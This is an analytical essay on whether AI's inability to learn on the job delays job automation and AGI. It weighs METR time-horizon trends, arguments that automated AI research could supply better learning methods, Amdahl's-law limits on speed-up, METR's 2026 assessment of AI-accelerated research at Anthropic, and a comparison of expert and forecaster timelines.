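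If every step carried the same risk of failure, the 50% horizon would always be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, for instance, the two horizons would be 69 and 22 steps. The ratios METR measured are larger, which suggests that random slips don't fully explain the failures. Some short tasks must have been consistently hard for the models, while some long ones were fairly easy.

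Whether learning from failure would help depends on whether the failures are random or have a consistent cause. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a test of financial and other documents correctly in all five of its attempts, according to IBTimes UK. At one extreme, each attempt at each question may have had the same 91% chance of success (0.91⁵ is about 62.5%), with failures occurring at random. A failure would then hold no particular lesson, but running the model five times and taking the most common answer would be right at least 99% of the time. At the other extreme, Astra may always answer 62.5% of the questions correctly and always get at least one of the five attempts wrong on the rest, for a reason it could learn to avoid, such as misreading a certain kind of table. One good correction could then fix many future answers, whereas repetition might just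 reproduce the mistake.

Learning on the job would probably solve part of the reliability problem. It would help most with errors that recur and that someone notices soon, such as entering prices in dollars where a company uses cents. It would do little for an occasional typing error, although an agent could learn to check its figures before sending them. It can't help with an error nobody notices. If an audit finds an agent's accounting mistake only after three years, the agent will have repeated it all that time, and every copy may have done the same.

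### Counting the delay once

The main remaining obstacle differs from job to job. For expense claims it is probably reliability, because the claims are much the same in many companies and developers can build copies of the software. The interview editor's main obstacle is learning one host's taste. For election campaigns it is the lack of data, since campaigns are rare and impossible to replay.

The obstacles also share causes. If models learned more from each attempt, they would need fewer campaigns to become good at politics, fewer corrections to satisfy the host, and fewer repetitions to stop making the same mistake with expenses. Better self-judgement would help them practise without an answer key and catch errors while working. A forecaster who adds one delay for data, another for reliability and a third for learning could therefore be counting the same missing ability three times. The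 trend in 80% horizons already includes past improvements in reliability, so adding a separate reliability delay to a forecast based on that trend would also be double counting.

Suppose a job requires solutions to all three problems, and each solution is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. The median arrival time for each solution is then five years.

- If one advance would solve all three, the median for automating the job is also five years.
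- If each needs a separate advance and researchers work on them at the same time, the median is about 7.9 years. By then each has a 79% chance of having arrived, so there is a 50% chance that all three have (0.79³).
- If researchers could start on each problem only after solving the one before, the median would be 15 years.

Only the last case justifies adding the delays together, and it is unrealistic because companies are already working on all three problems. In this example, a forecaster who believes Greenblatt's account should stay near five years, while one who thinks reliability, scarce data and learning need quite different solutions should move towards eight.

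## Could automated AI research supply the missing ability?

Both estimates, five years and eight, assume that research continues at a steady pace, but Daniel Kokotajlo expects AI to speed it up. In his comment on Patel's December 2025 essay, he considered someone who thinks continual learning, meaning AI that keeps learning from its work as people do, is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace. That person might also expect a model like "Claude Opus 7.7" to do nearly all the coding at an AI company in a few years, and to be fairly good at analysing experiments and suggesting new ones. The remaining research, which would take 5 to 15 years at the current pace, would then take 1 to 3 years.

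These numbers imply a fivefold speed-up, which shortens the pessimistic estimate far more than the optimistic one. If AI takes over the coding in five years, a 10-year wait becomes 6 years and a 20-year wait becomes 8. For someone with little idea how hard the learning problem is, the main uncertainty would then be when AI will be good enough to speed up the research.

*AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, describes how this might happen. As he summarised it in his reply to Patel's June 2025 essay, the company in the scenario starts with a crude method, fine-tuning its model every week, and later every day, on new data that increasingly comes from real jobs. At the video company, what the host said on Monday would be in the model's weights by the following week, and eventually by Tuesday. By mid-2027, AI has sped up research enough for the company to find a more elegant method that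 works more like human learning. In December 2025 Kokotajlo still expected roughly this sequence, but on a slower timeline.

AI companies can already fine-tune a model every week, so the scenario depends on faster research to find the better method.

### Finding the method before learning the jobs

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives a fuller account of why research might come first. It predicts that AI companies will keep scaling up their models until AI matches people at AI research. AI would then improve its own software very quickly inside a data centre, with roughly the same number of chips. The essay calls this a software intelligence explosion. AI would learn most of the economy's other jobs only after that.

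Automating AI research first is meant to answer a common objection to fast automation, which is that today's models might need millions of examples of every job, and collecting them could take decades. If automated researchers found a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's, AI would need only as many examples as a person does, and could learn from ones that are just as messy.

Forethought argues that learning algorithms apply to new subjects much better than trained networks do, so a method developed in a data centre may also work in an office. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one algorithm to master both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was invented for text and also works for images, sound and controlling robots. A company could develop a method on coding and mathematics, test it on *World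 of Warcraft*, accounting software and old government computer systems, and keep changing it until it worked on all of them.

That is a good reason to expect a new method to work in many subjects, but a weaker reason to expect it to learn from the kind of feedback people get at work. A method could learn chess, Go and accounting software quickly and still fail to connect the host's remark in February with an interview in July, because none of those tests involves a vague remark that matters only once, five months later. Researchers would have to deliberately build tests that include such remarks.

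Forethought thinks that once the method existed, collecting the data could be quick. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from (1,000 × 4 ÷ 12 ≈ 333). Recordings from 1,000 video editors could teach it to edit. But it would have to shadow one host's own editor, as an apprentice would, to learn what that host likes, and Forethought accepts that this would be slower.

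Companies might also refuse to share their data. In Forethought's example, three companies in the sandwich industry sell bread, butter and cheese, and each earns $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, but the third could demand $4 of that because nobody could replace what it knew. The two sellers would be left with $1 between them, half of what they earned before. Selling together would make everyone richer, but each company would do better by being the last to agree, so the deal might never happen.

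The essay still predicts that most companies will reach agreements, for example by paying for an AI that learns their business and works only for them. Its guess is that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the software intelligence explosion. If the explosion took one or two years, most of that work would be automatable two or three years after AI matched human researchers. This allows little time for the slow approvals and reorganisation that Amodei described. Even if the guess is off by several years, the date when most work becomes automatable would depend mainly on when AI can do AI research, and much less on how long it takes to collect examples of every job.

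### Can a poor learner discover a better way to learn?

Patel thinks this plan has the order backwards. It reminded him of the old joke "We're losing money on every sale, but we'll make it up in volume." People, who can all learn as children do, have been trying to find the algorithm for general intelligence for most of a century. He found it "super implausible" that AI systems without that ability to learn would find the algorithm, however many copies worked on it.

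But a process can produce an ability that it lacks. Evolution, for example, produced children who learn in ways that evolution can't. Patel himself suggested on Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026 that evolution probably found the right settings and goals for learning in the brain, and that each person acquires the detailed knowledge during their life. Evolution took billions of years, however, so this shows only that a blind search can succeed. An AI company would need a much faster search.

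Kokotajlo answered Patel that AI agents would only have to speed up the usual process of research, not make the discovery alone. Human researchers, who can learn from a few failed experiments, could still choose the direction while AI wrote the code, ran the tests and reported the results. Patel's objection is stronger against plans in which AI replaces the researchers before anyone has solved the learning problem.

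Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in *Import AI 455* (2026) that a huge amount of science consists of choosing a direction, running experiments and checking that the results make sense. He thinks AI is getting good at the core skills involved. One piece of evidence is CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is a useful research skill, but someone else has already chosen the question and found an experiment that works.

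Research on learning suits AI better than editing interviews does, because a computer can score much of it. An automated researcher could test a new learning method by giving a model 20 examples of an unfamiliar task and measuring how well it does on others. It could then reset the model and try a different method, repeating this thousands of times. The AI company also controls where its automated researchers work, so it can study every mistake they make and build practice tasks from them, which nobody can do with a jury or an election. In this kind of work, a narrow skill and a very large number of experiments could replace a good deal of human insight.

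They are less likely to replace research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth testing. Forethought concedes that there is plenty of data on coding but little on taste, and that this shortage could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Companies might have to record their researchers' screens, or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. Taste matters most for large training runs, because they are so expensive that a company can do only a few. A researcher who needs a thousand failures to learn which ideas are bad would be no use for choosing those runs.

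Taste also goes out of date. Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invented a successor, the only material to learn from at first would be the AI's own few papers. A good human researcher could read them and start work, but a model would need many varied examples. AI that matches people at using existing methods could therefore fall behind them at using methods it invented itself. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". It expects companies to address this by having AI write the missing examples or by improving how AI learns, and would be surprised if data problems made the software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

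A reader of the essay was less sure, because researchers have to keep forming new judgements from a few recent results as research moves on. The reader thought there was a good chance that research could not keep accelerating unless AI could learn from about as few examples as people do. This is a better version of Patel's objection because it identifies where learning matters in research. If the reader is right, AI could speed up research for a while, but people would have to supply the judgement until they or the AI found a better learning method.

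Ryan Greenblatt guessed, in a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay, that AI would fully automate AI research before it matched the best human sample efficiency. Companies can make up for inefficient learning with more practice tasks, more computing power and far more data than a person could use. He also thinks an AI that learned as efficiently as people, with only as much computing power as a brain, would far surpass them almost at once, so it would be surprising if no weaker AI could automate AI research first.

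Greenblatt's reasoning seems sound for the parts of research that produce a lot of data. For the rest, Forethought suggests that AI could match human output by constantly checking and testing its work, with its speed and numbers compensating for its weaknesses. That could work when testing a bad idea takes an hour of computing, but it would be very wasteful when the test takes a month on most of a company's chips.

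### Why are the companies teaching office skills?

Patel had also taken the PowerPoint training as a sign that the companies don't expect an automated researcher soon. One reader replied on Dwarkesh Podcast's site that OpenAI probably wanted to sell specialised models to banks in the short term, but said that buying data from a much wider range of jobs would count against this explanation. By June 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast was citing job listings for people to polish Word files, draft securities filings and write market research, which by the reader's test made Patel's interpretation more likely.

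The amounts are small, though. Forethought puts the annualised revenue of Mercor and Surge AI, two large suppliers of such data, at about $2 billion and $1 billion, and some of that doesn't come from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have combined annualised revenue of roughly $131 billion, so they can easily afford this training in case automated research takes longer than they expect.

Patel also became less certain about the research plan. In June 2026 he called it an open question whether AI without human-level sample efficiency could solve the remaining problems. He complained that people either dismiss the idea that AI could speed up AI research or "assume that God pops out the other end".

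### The parts that AI can't speed up

Whatever the order, Amdahl's law limits the gain, as it does in software projects. If R is the number of years of research left at today's pace, s is the speed-up and f is the share of the work that can't go any faster, then

time left = R × [f + (1 − f) ÷ s].

If the research would take ten years at the current pace, speeding up all of it fivefold would cut that to two years. If 40% of the work can't be sped up, that part would still take four years and the rest would take 1.2, for a total of 5.2 years.

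| Share of work that can't be sped up | 2-fold speed-up | 5-fold speed-up | 50-fold speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 years | 2 years | 0.2 years |
| 10% | 5.5 years | 2.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 40% | 7 years | 5.2 years | 4.1 years |

In the last row, raising the speed-up from fivefold to fiftyfold saves only about a year. Finding a way to speed up the fixed part would save much more. Another reader on Dwarkesh Podcast's site similarly said that automating all of AI research would probably be far more valuable than automating 90% or 99% of it.

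Some of the fixed part may shrink. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, the time people took to review it became the limit, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. AI could eventually do most of the reviewing too, but waiting for chips is harder to avoid.

Testing whether an AI learns on the job can take months, even if AI automates the research. To find out whether an AI editor is still improving after six months with one host, someone may have to let it work with the host for six months. If researchers needed three such trials, each based on the results of the last, the trials would take a year and a half, however fast AI wrote the code. Researchers could save time by replaying the corrections that a host once gave a human editor, but they couldn't learn from those how the host would have reacted to the AI's edits.

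An AI that has only just caught up with human researchers would also probably not speed up progress fivefold. Forethought defines catching up as the point when a company would make about as much progress with only its AI as with only its people. Because the two have different strengths, together they might do ten times as much thinking as the people alone. Progress also depends on computing for experiments, so Forethought assumes that thinking accounts for about half of progress. Software would then improve about three times as fast (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2), and AI as a whole about twice as fast.

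A better learning algorithm is software, so the higher figure applies, and ten years of work would take a little over three. By the same rule, a fivefold speed-up would require 25 times as much thinking (25^0.5 = 5). Kokotajlo's figure therefore fits a time when AI is already well ahead of human researchers. Forethought also warns that some new algorithms outperform older ones only when given more computing power and data. If that is common, software might improve only half as fast when computing power stays the same, which could prevent the acceleration altogether.

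### Is there a pace to multiply?

All these calculations start with how many years the progress would take at today's pace, and nobody knows that number for on-the-job learning. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said it wasn't clear that training had become much more sample-efficient in the last few years. He attributed most of the improvement in models to companies giving them more and better data. Forethought disagrees with him on much else, but is also unsure how much the sample efficiency of training has improved.

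Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a model needs to reach the same ability. That measure has improved quickly, but better data can improve it without making the model a better learner. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes research on data as the foundation of algorithmic progress, and Forethought thinks data may explain a large part of the measured gains.

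Suppose AI needs a thousandfold improvement in sample efficiency, or about ten doublings. If sample efficiency has been doubling every year, that would take ten years at today's pace and two years at five times that pace. If it has been doubling every five years, the same fivefold speed-up would still leave ten years of work. Someone who thinks there has been almost no progress so far could therefore accept everything Kokotajlo says about faster research and still expect a long wait.

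Progress may not come in regular doublings. One good idea could replace many small improvements, and faster research would let companies try more ideas. AI might also make up for not learning on the job by learning in context. Forethought expects in-context learning to improve massively once AI is doing the research, though it thinks models may first need a way to store thoughts that aren't in words. These are reasons to take the fast scenario seriously, but they also make it harder to say what rate of progress a fivefold speed-up would multiply.

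### How much faster research had become by late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), up from under 1% in February. IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

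"Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, but it was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it. Anthropic produced these figures itself and used its own model to do the ratings.

The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up the work. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the company would work only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with the rest of the work, or smaller, since people have to check its work.

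In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its survey of employees also provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. METR criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, a possibility Kokotajlo's argument relies on.

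The best evidence so far comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research with access to information about training, computing and unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives the main result, published on 5 November 2026, which is that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on a combined index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason.

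According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share. After allowing for more sources of error, METR estimated the acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times.

Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. This may be compatible with a 1.9-fold acceleration. By Forethought's rule, 12 times as much thinking would make software improve about 3.5 times as fast (12^0.5), and AI as a whole a little over twice as fast. The 12-fold figure also describes the newest model, while the benchmark trend covers a whole year. But the figure comes from informal polls, so METR's doubts about the earlier staff survey apply here too.

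The benchmark result has problems too. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published report, and METR said the published version leaves out most of the evidence it considered most useful. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Diario Popular reports that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. It also reports that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

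METR's result is still a serious problem for the view that AI has to learn on the job before it can speed up AI research. Anthropic's models seem to have made its research substantially faster, even though a model's weights normally stay fixed in use. But the models mainly assisted people who stayed in control, so the result doesn't test Patel's claim that AI couldn't find a better way to learn by itself. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its own target of an AI researcher by March 2028.

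If progress on learning sped up by the same factor as progress on Anthropic's index, ten years of work would take about 5.3 years at 1.9 times the old pace, and between 3.3 and 7.7 years across METR's wider range. That speed-up is large, but far short of Kokotajlo's fivefold one. These figures don't need lengthening to allow for code review or slow experiments, because those delays were already holding Anthropic back when METR measured its progress. The speed-up could also keep growing. If research ran at 1.9 times the old pace for one year, three times for the next and five times after that, the ten years of work would take about three.

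Companies may also choose to go slower than they could. In 2026, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. An agreement to limit automated research would delay a discovery that depended on such research, however capable the models were.

Ho and Whitfill, who work at Epoch AI, think the debate about accelerating research rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. To measure progress in on-the-job learning, a company could take the best training method from each of the last several years, use each one to teach the same model the same set of unfamiliar skills, and count how many examples each method needed. If the number had been falling steadily, and began to fall faster as AI took over more of the research, Kokotajlo's estimate of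 a few years would look much more plausible. If the number had hardly changed while benchmark scores rose sharply, that would be good reason to think research was speeding up without getting much closer to AI that learns as people do.

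## How do forecasters weigh the gap against scaling trends?

Nobody has measured how fast AI is getting better at learning, so many forecasters start by extending a trend that has been measured, such as the length of task a model can complete. They then decide whether the learning gap justifies a later date than the trend gives. Patel's 2032 date depended on the gap. The AI Futures Project doesn't list the gap as an input to its forecasting model, and in November 2026 it moved its dates years earlier for a different reason.

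### Extending METR's trend

METR estimates a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, by fitting a curve of its success rate against task length. Most of the tasks are in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours. METR corrected its method that month, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, a small change compared with the growth between models.

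The doubling time is 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is about 3.4 doublings beyond 16 hours. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, AI would reach that horizon around January 2027 at the faster rate and January 2028 at the slower one.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo thought the faster rate would more likely than not slow within a year or two. He suggested that progress had sped up because companies began to scale up reinforcement learning in 2024, and that they would have to slow down once reinforcement learning took up most of their training budget. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up instead.

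The trend is also getting harder to measure. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Kokotajlo had feared that METR would have more or less given up by 2027, because longer tasks cost more to build and to pay people to attempt. Forecasters might then be unable to tell steady growth from a sudden jump. He also noticed that more skilled people tended to do METR's longer tasks, and that a model could improve on some tasks and get a shorter horizon because of how METR fits the curve. He guessed that neither flaw made much difference.

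The choice of tasks matters much more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on a class of software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of four. On tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, the horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore have a horizon of 320 hours on the easily checked tasks, but five to eight hours on an AI company's ordinary work.

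### Does the trend already include the gap?

Someone who saw GPT-4 lose its way after a few minutes in 2023 might have added several years to their forecast because of this. By August 2025, the time horizon, or the length of tasks AI systems can complete, was 60 times longer. Researchers had found ways around this obstacle and others while the trend continued, so its slope already reflects how long that work takes. A forecaster who adds time for each new obstacle will keep predicting dates that are too late. Kokotajlo has a similar idea in mind when he describes the last ten years as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome".

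This reply works only for obstacles that held models back on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects that such tests need work that a computer can mark as a success or a failure, which favours clear-cut tasks over the messier work of real jobs. If a task comes with everything a skilled stranger needs, a model can do it without learning anything about the employer. Horizons on such tasks could keep doubling whether or not anyone solved on-the-job learning, so the trend would not help predict when someone will solve it.

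Which side is right may depend on how long the tasks are. The AI Futures Project recommended a toy model to one of its readers that helps to show why. Suppose an AI starts a task with a head start, because it knows more, but a person makes faster progress with each extra hour. The AI's horizon is the point where the person catches up:

horizon = AI's head start ÷ (person's gain per hour − AI's gain per hour).

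With invented numbers, it works out like this:

| AI's head start | Person's gain per hour | AI's gain per hour | Horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 points | 5 | 2 | 10 hours |
| 60 points | 5 | 2 | 20 hours |
| 30 points | 5 | 4 | 30 hours |
| 30 points | 5 | 4.9 | 300 hours |
| 30 points | 5 | 5 | No limit |

More training in advance increases the AI's head start, but doubling the head start only doubles the horizon. Once the AI uses each hour nearly as well as the person does, getting better at using time has a much larger effect. Using time well includes learning from what has happened so far, so horizons of many months would be hard to reach without some progress on learning. A forecaster who extends the trend that far and then adds a delay for learning is probably counting at least part of the gap twice. This risk is much lower for a horizon of 16 hours, because a good head start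 may be enough to reach it.

The toy model also explains why the AI Futures Project prefers a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, the horizon must at some point become infinite. A reader who described himself as a physicist replied that nobody needs an infinite horizon. A software engineer might do ten years of uninterrupted work in a career, he argued, so an AI with a ten-year horizon at 80% success would already be superhuman. He also pointed out that performance usually rises more and more slowly as time or computing increases, and sometimes stops rising altogether.

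Even an AI that improved as much per hour as a person would have to retain that improvement from one task to the next. The toy model leaves this out. METR's tasks are self-contained, but the host needs to bring what was learned in one interview to the next, a week later.

Records of real work could help settle the dispute, but the two sources that use them disagree. Redwood Research found that the gap between METR's tasks and AI companies' internal tasks didn't seem to be growing rapidly. Naam later wrote that it is growing all the time. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

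The effect on timelines depends on whether AI's time horizon grows as fast on internal tasks as on METR's. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours on METR's tasks and doubles every four months, while the horizon on internal tasks is a third as long. If both double at the same rate, AI reaches a one-month horizon on METR's tasks in about 14 months and on internal tasks in about 20, a delay of six months. If the internal horizon instead doubles every eight months, reaching one month takes about 40 months. The delay is then more than two years, and it is greater for longer horizons.

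Naam's comparison covers four months and uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which hasn't published records as detailed as OpenAI's. Internal tasks may also be harder because their goals are vague or their results are difficult to check. To find out whether learning is responsible, OpenAI could separate tasks a newcomer could do from tasks that require knowing the project. If horizons grew equally fast on both, the trend would need at most a fixed correction. If they grew only on the first kind, the result would support Patel's argument.

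Kokotajlo has also asked for data on how quickly a model's performance rises as it spends longer on a task, compared with a person's. He said this data could change his forecast a lot in either direction.

### How the AI Futures Model arrives at a date

The AI Futures Model starts from METR's horizons but plots them against effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in software. It then goes through roughly these steps:

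1. The forecaster guesses what time horizon an automated coder would need, and the trend gives the effective compute required.
2. The model projects how fast companies will add computing power and researchers. It lets AI speed up the research as it gets better at coding, with diminishing returns.
3. After the automated coder, it projects AI's research taste until it matches that of the best human researcher. This is the superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best people in the world with no AI.
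4. It then estimates, very roughly, when AI will match top experts at almost all other cognitive work.
5. The model repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which produces a range of dates.

The project says that only some of the values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The required horizon is among the hardest to guess. Lifland put it at 125 years, while Kokotajlo wondered whether one month at an 80% success rate might be enough. The two figures are about 10.6 doublings apart, which would take three and a half years at four months per doubling, or six years at METR's original estimate of 207 days per doubling.

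None of the inputs described is the date when AI learns on the job. Someone who thought coders needed a lot of local knowledge could choose a longer required horizon, but nothing in the model would show why. The same problem is larger in the last stage, which converts skill at AI research into skill at everything else, because the video editor's job depends on local knowledge much more than a coder's does.

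Each forecaster judges the effect of continual learning, meaning learning that continues after deployment, outside the model. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032. His two main reasons were possible mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. The second reason overlaps with Patel's argument, but Lifland didn't mention on-the-job learning in this summary.

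Kokotajlo considered continual learning and data efficiency the two most plausible limits of current methods, and wouldn't have been surprised if AI had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level. But he also thought human-level learning might be only a few years away, and that AI could automate research without it. He kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides, with a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. In what is evidently his reply to a reader, he guessed that continual learning would be mostly solved by January 2029 or 2030, shortly before AGI.

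### Why the dates moved

The model had replaced an earlier one for *AI 2027* that a blogger called titotal had criticised in detail. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project admitted a few mistakes but rejected most of the criticism. With Lifland's inputs, the new model put full coding automation up to five years later than the old one. About two of those years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding was fully automated. Slower growth in computing and staff, the need for computing to run experiments, and revised estimates of the horizon trend each added about one year. None of the five years came from a new view of on-the-job learning.

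The dates then moved the other way:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Mid-2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount | Faster recent progress |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 | Superhuman AI researcher in about 2030 | Two more ways to set the date |
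| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both forecasters' dates for the automated coder more than a year earlier. At the time, the project thought time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They weren't sure that any finite horizon corresponded to an automated coder. Their favourite alternative was coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI. The method extrapolates the uplift minus one, since an uplift of one means AI gives no help. If engineers were 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubled every six months, they would be five times as fast after a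 year and a half. Some of what AI lacks in a real workplace would lower the measured uplift, so Naam's objection applies less to this measure than to METR's tasks. But the method works only if uplift is measured accurately, and employees are poor judges of it.

The largest change followed METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. (If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI's contribution alone would make it 1 + 0.72, or about 1.7, times as fast.) Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the probability of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%.

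The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating employees' own estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from running the AI Futures Model and keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration. When they also required the effect to have been 1.2-fold in May, the date was later.

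The February 2027 estimate deserves less weight than the others. The observed acceleration was very unlikely under the model, so the simulations that match it are unusual, and the forecasters don't yet know why the model was wrong. The methods also share much of their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the evidence withheld from readers had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

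The report gives these forecasters one good reason not to add a delay for learning. METR looked for obstacles that would stop further progress at Anthropic and saw no evidence of significant ones, according to The Indian Express. Because this finding is about AI research inside one company, it is much weaker evidence about the last stage of the model, where AI has to take over everyone else's work.

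### What if learning is solved, or needs a new paradigm?

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, argues that continual learning may increase adoption without bringing AGI closer. An AI that remembered what each host liked could take over a lot of editing, and companies that had given up on AI might start paying for it. But it might be no better at hard research problems than before. If the arrival of AGI depends on those problems, solving continual learning would have a large effect on the economy but little effect on when AGI arrives.

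His argument would be a problem for forecasts based on revenue. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project assumed that leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, and calculated that it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. If remembering customers' preferences tripled revenue in a year, this method would put AGI a little over nine months earlier (log 3 ÷ log 4.1 = 0.78 years), even though AI might be no closer to automating research. The extra revenue could still help indirectly by paying for more chips.

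Nesov's argument depends on what AGI means. It fits a definition based on research ability or on a model's best performance. Under a definition that covers 95% of knowledge work, an AI that learned each employer's business would be much closer to AGI, because learning the business is the part of many jobs that AI previously couldn't do.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues against taking comfort in the idea that AI needs a new paradigm, a fundamentally different way of building or training it. That need is a reason to expect delay only if the paradigm will take a long time to find. Kokotajlo has suggested assigning a yearly probability to the arrival of new paradigms. Two forecasters could agree that AI needs a new paradigm, but if one put the chance of solving on-the-job learning at 5% a year and the other at 15%, the first would reach even odds after about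 13.5 years and the second after a little over four.

New methods have also arrived without interrupting the trend. If Kokotajlo was right, reinforcement learning made time horizons grow faster from 2024. But companies could adopt it quickly because they already knew how to do it and had tasks with checkable answers. Learning from an employer's vague remarks may take longer to develop, so past paradigms are only a rough guide to the chance of it arriving in a given year.

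### Current forecasts

The experts and prediction sites outside the AI companies have given much later dates than the AI Futures Project. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Metaculus is a website that combines many volunteers' predictions, and its dates here are from July 2026.

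| Forecaster | Ability | Date | Condition | Is on-the-job learning a reason for the date? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | No, though he considers it a plausible limit |
| Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | Median 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | No |
| Both, with their co-authors | Automating all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | None given separately | No |
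| Amodei | "A country of geniuses in a data center" | 2027 or early 2028, as a hunch | None given | No, he thinks in-context learning may be enough |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 | The median doesn't reveal this |
| The institute's superforecasters | Same | Median 2047 | Same | The median doesn't reveal this |
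| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None | The combined date doesn't reveal this |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None | The combined date doesn't reveal this |

The experts' median forecast of 2050 assumes that most of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which makes the forecast look earlier than it is. They gave that condition an 80% chance of being met, so the forecast implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.5 × 0.8).

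Different definitions explain some of the spread, since AI could match the best researchers before it can do every office job, but they can't explain all of it. The AI Futures Project's definition of automating all white-collar work is at least as demanding as the institute's definition of AGI, yet the project's forecasters put the chance of that automation before 2028 as high as 65%. They expect AI to speed up AI research very quickly, and the median expert evidently doesn't. Timing may also explain some of the difference, because the panel and Metaculus made these forecasts before METR's report.

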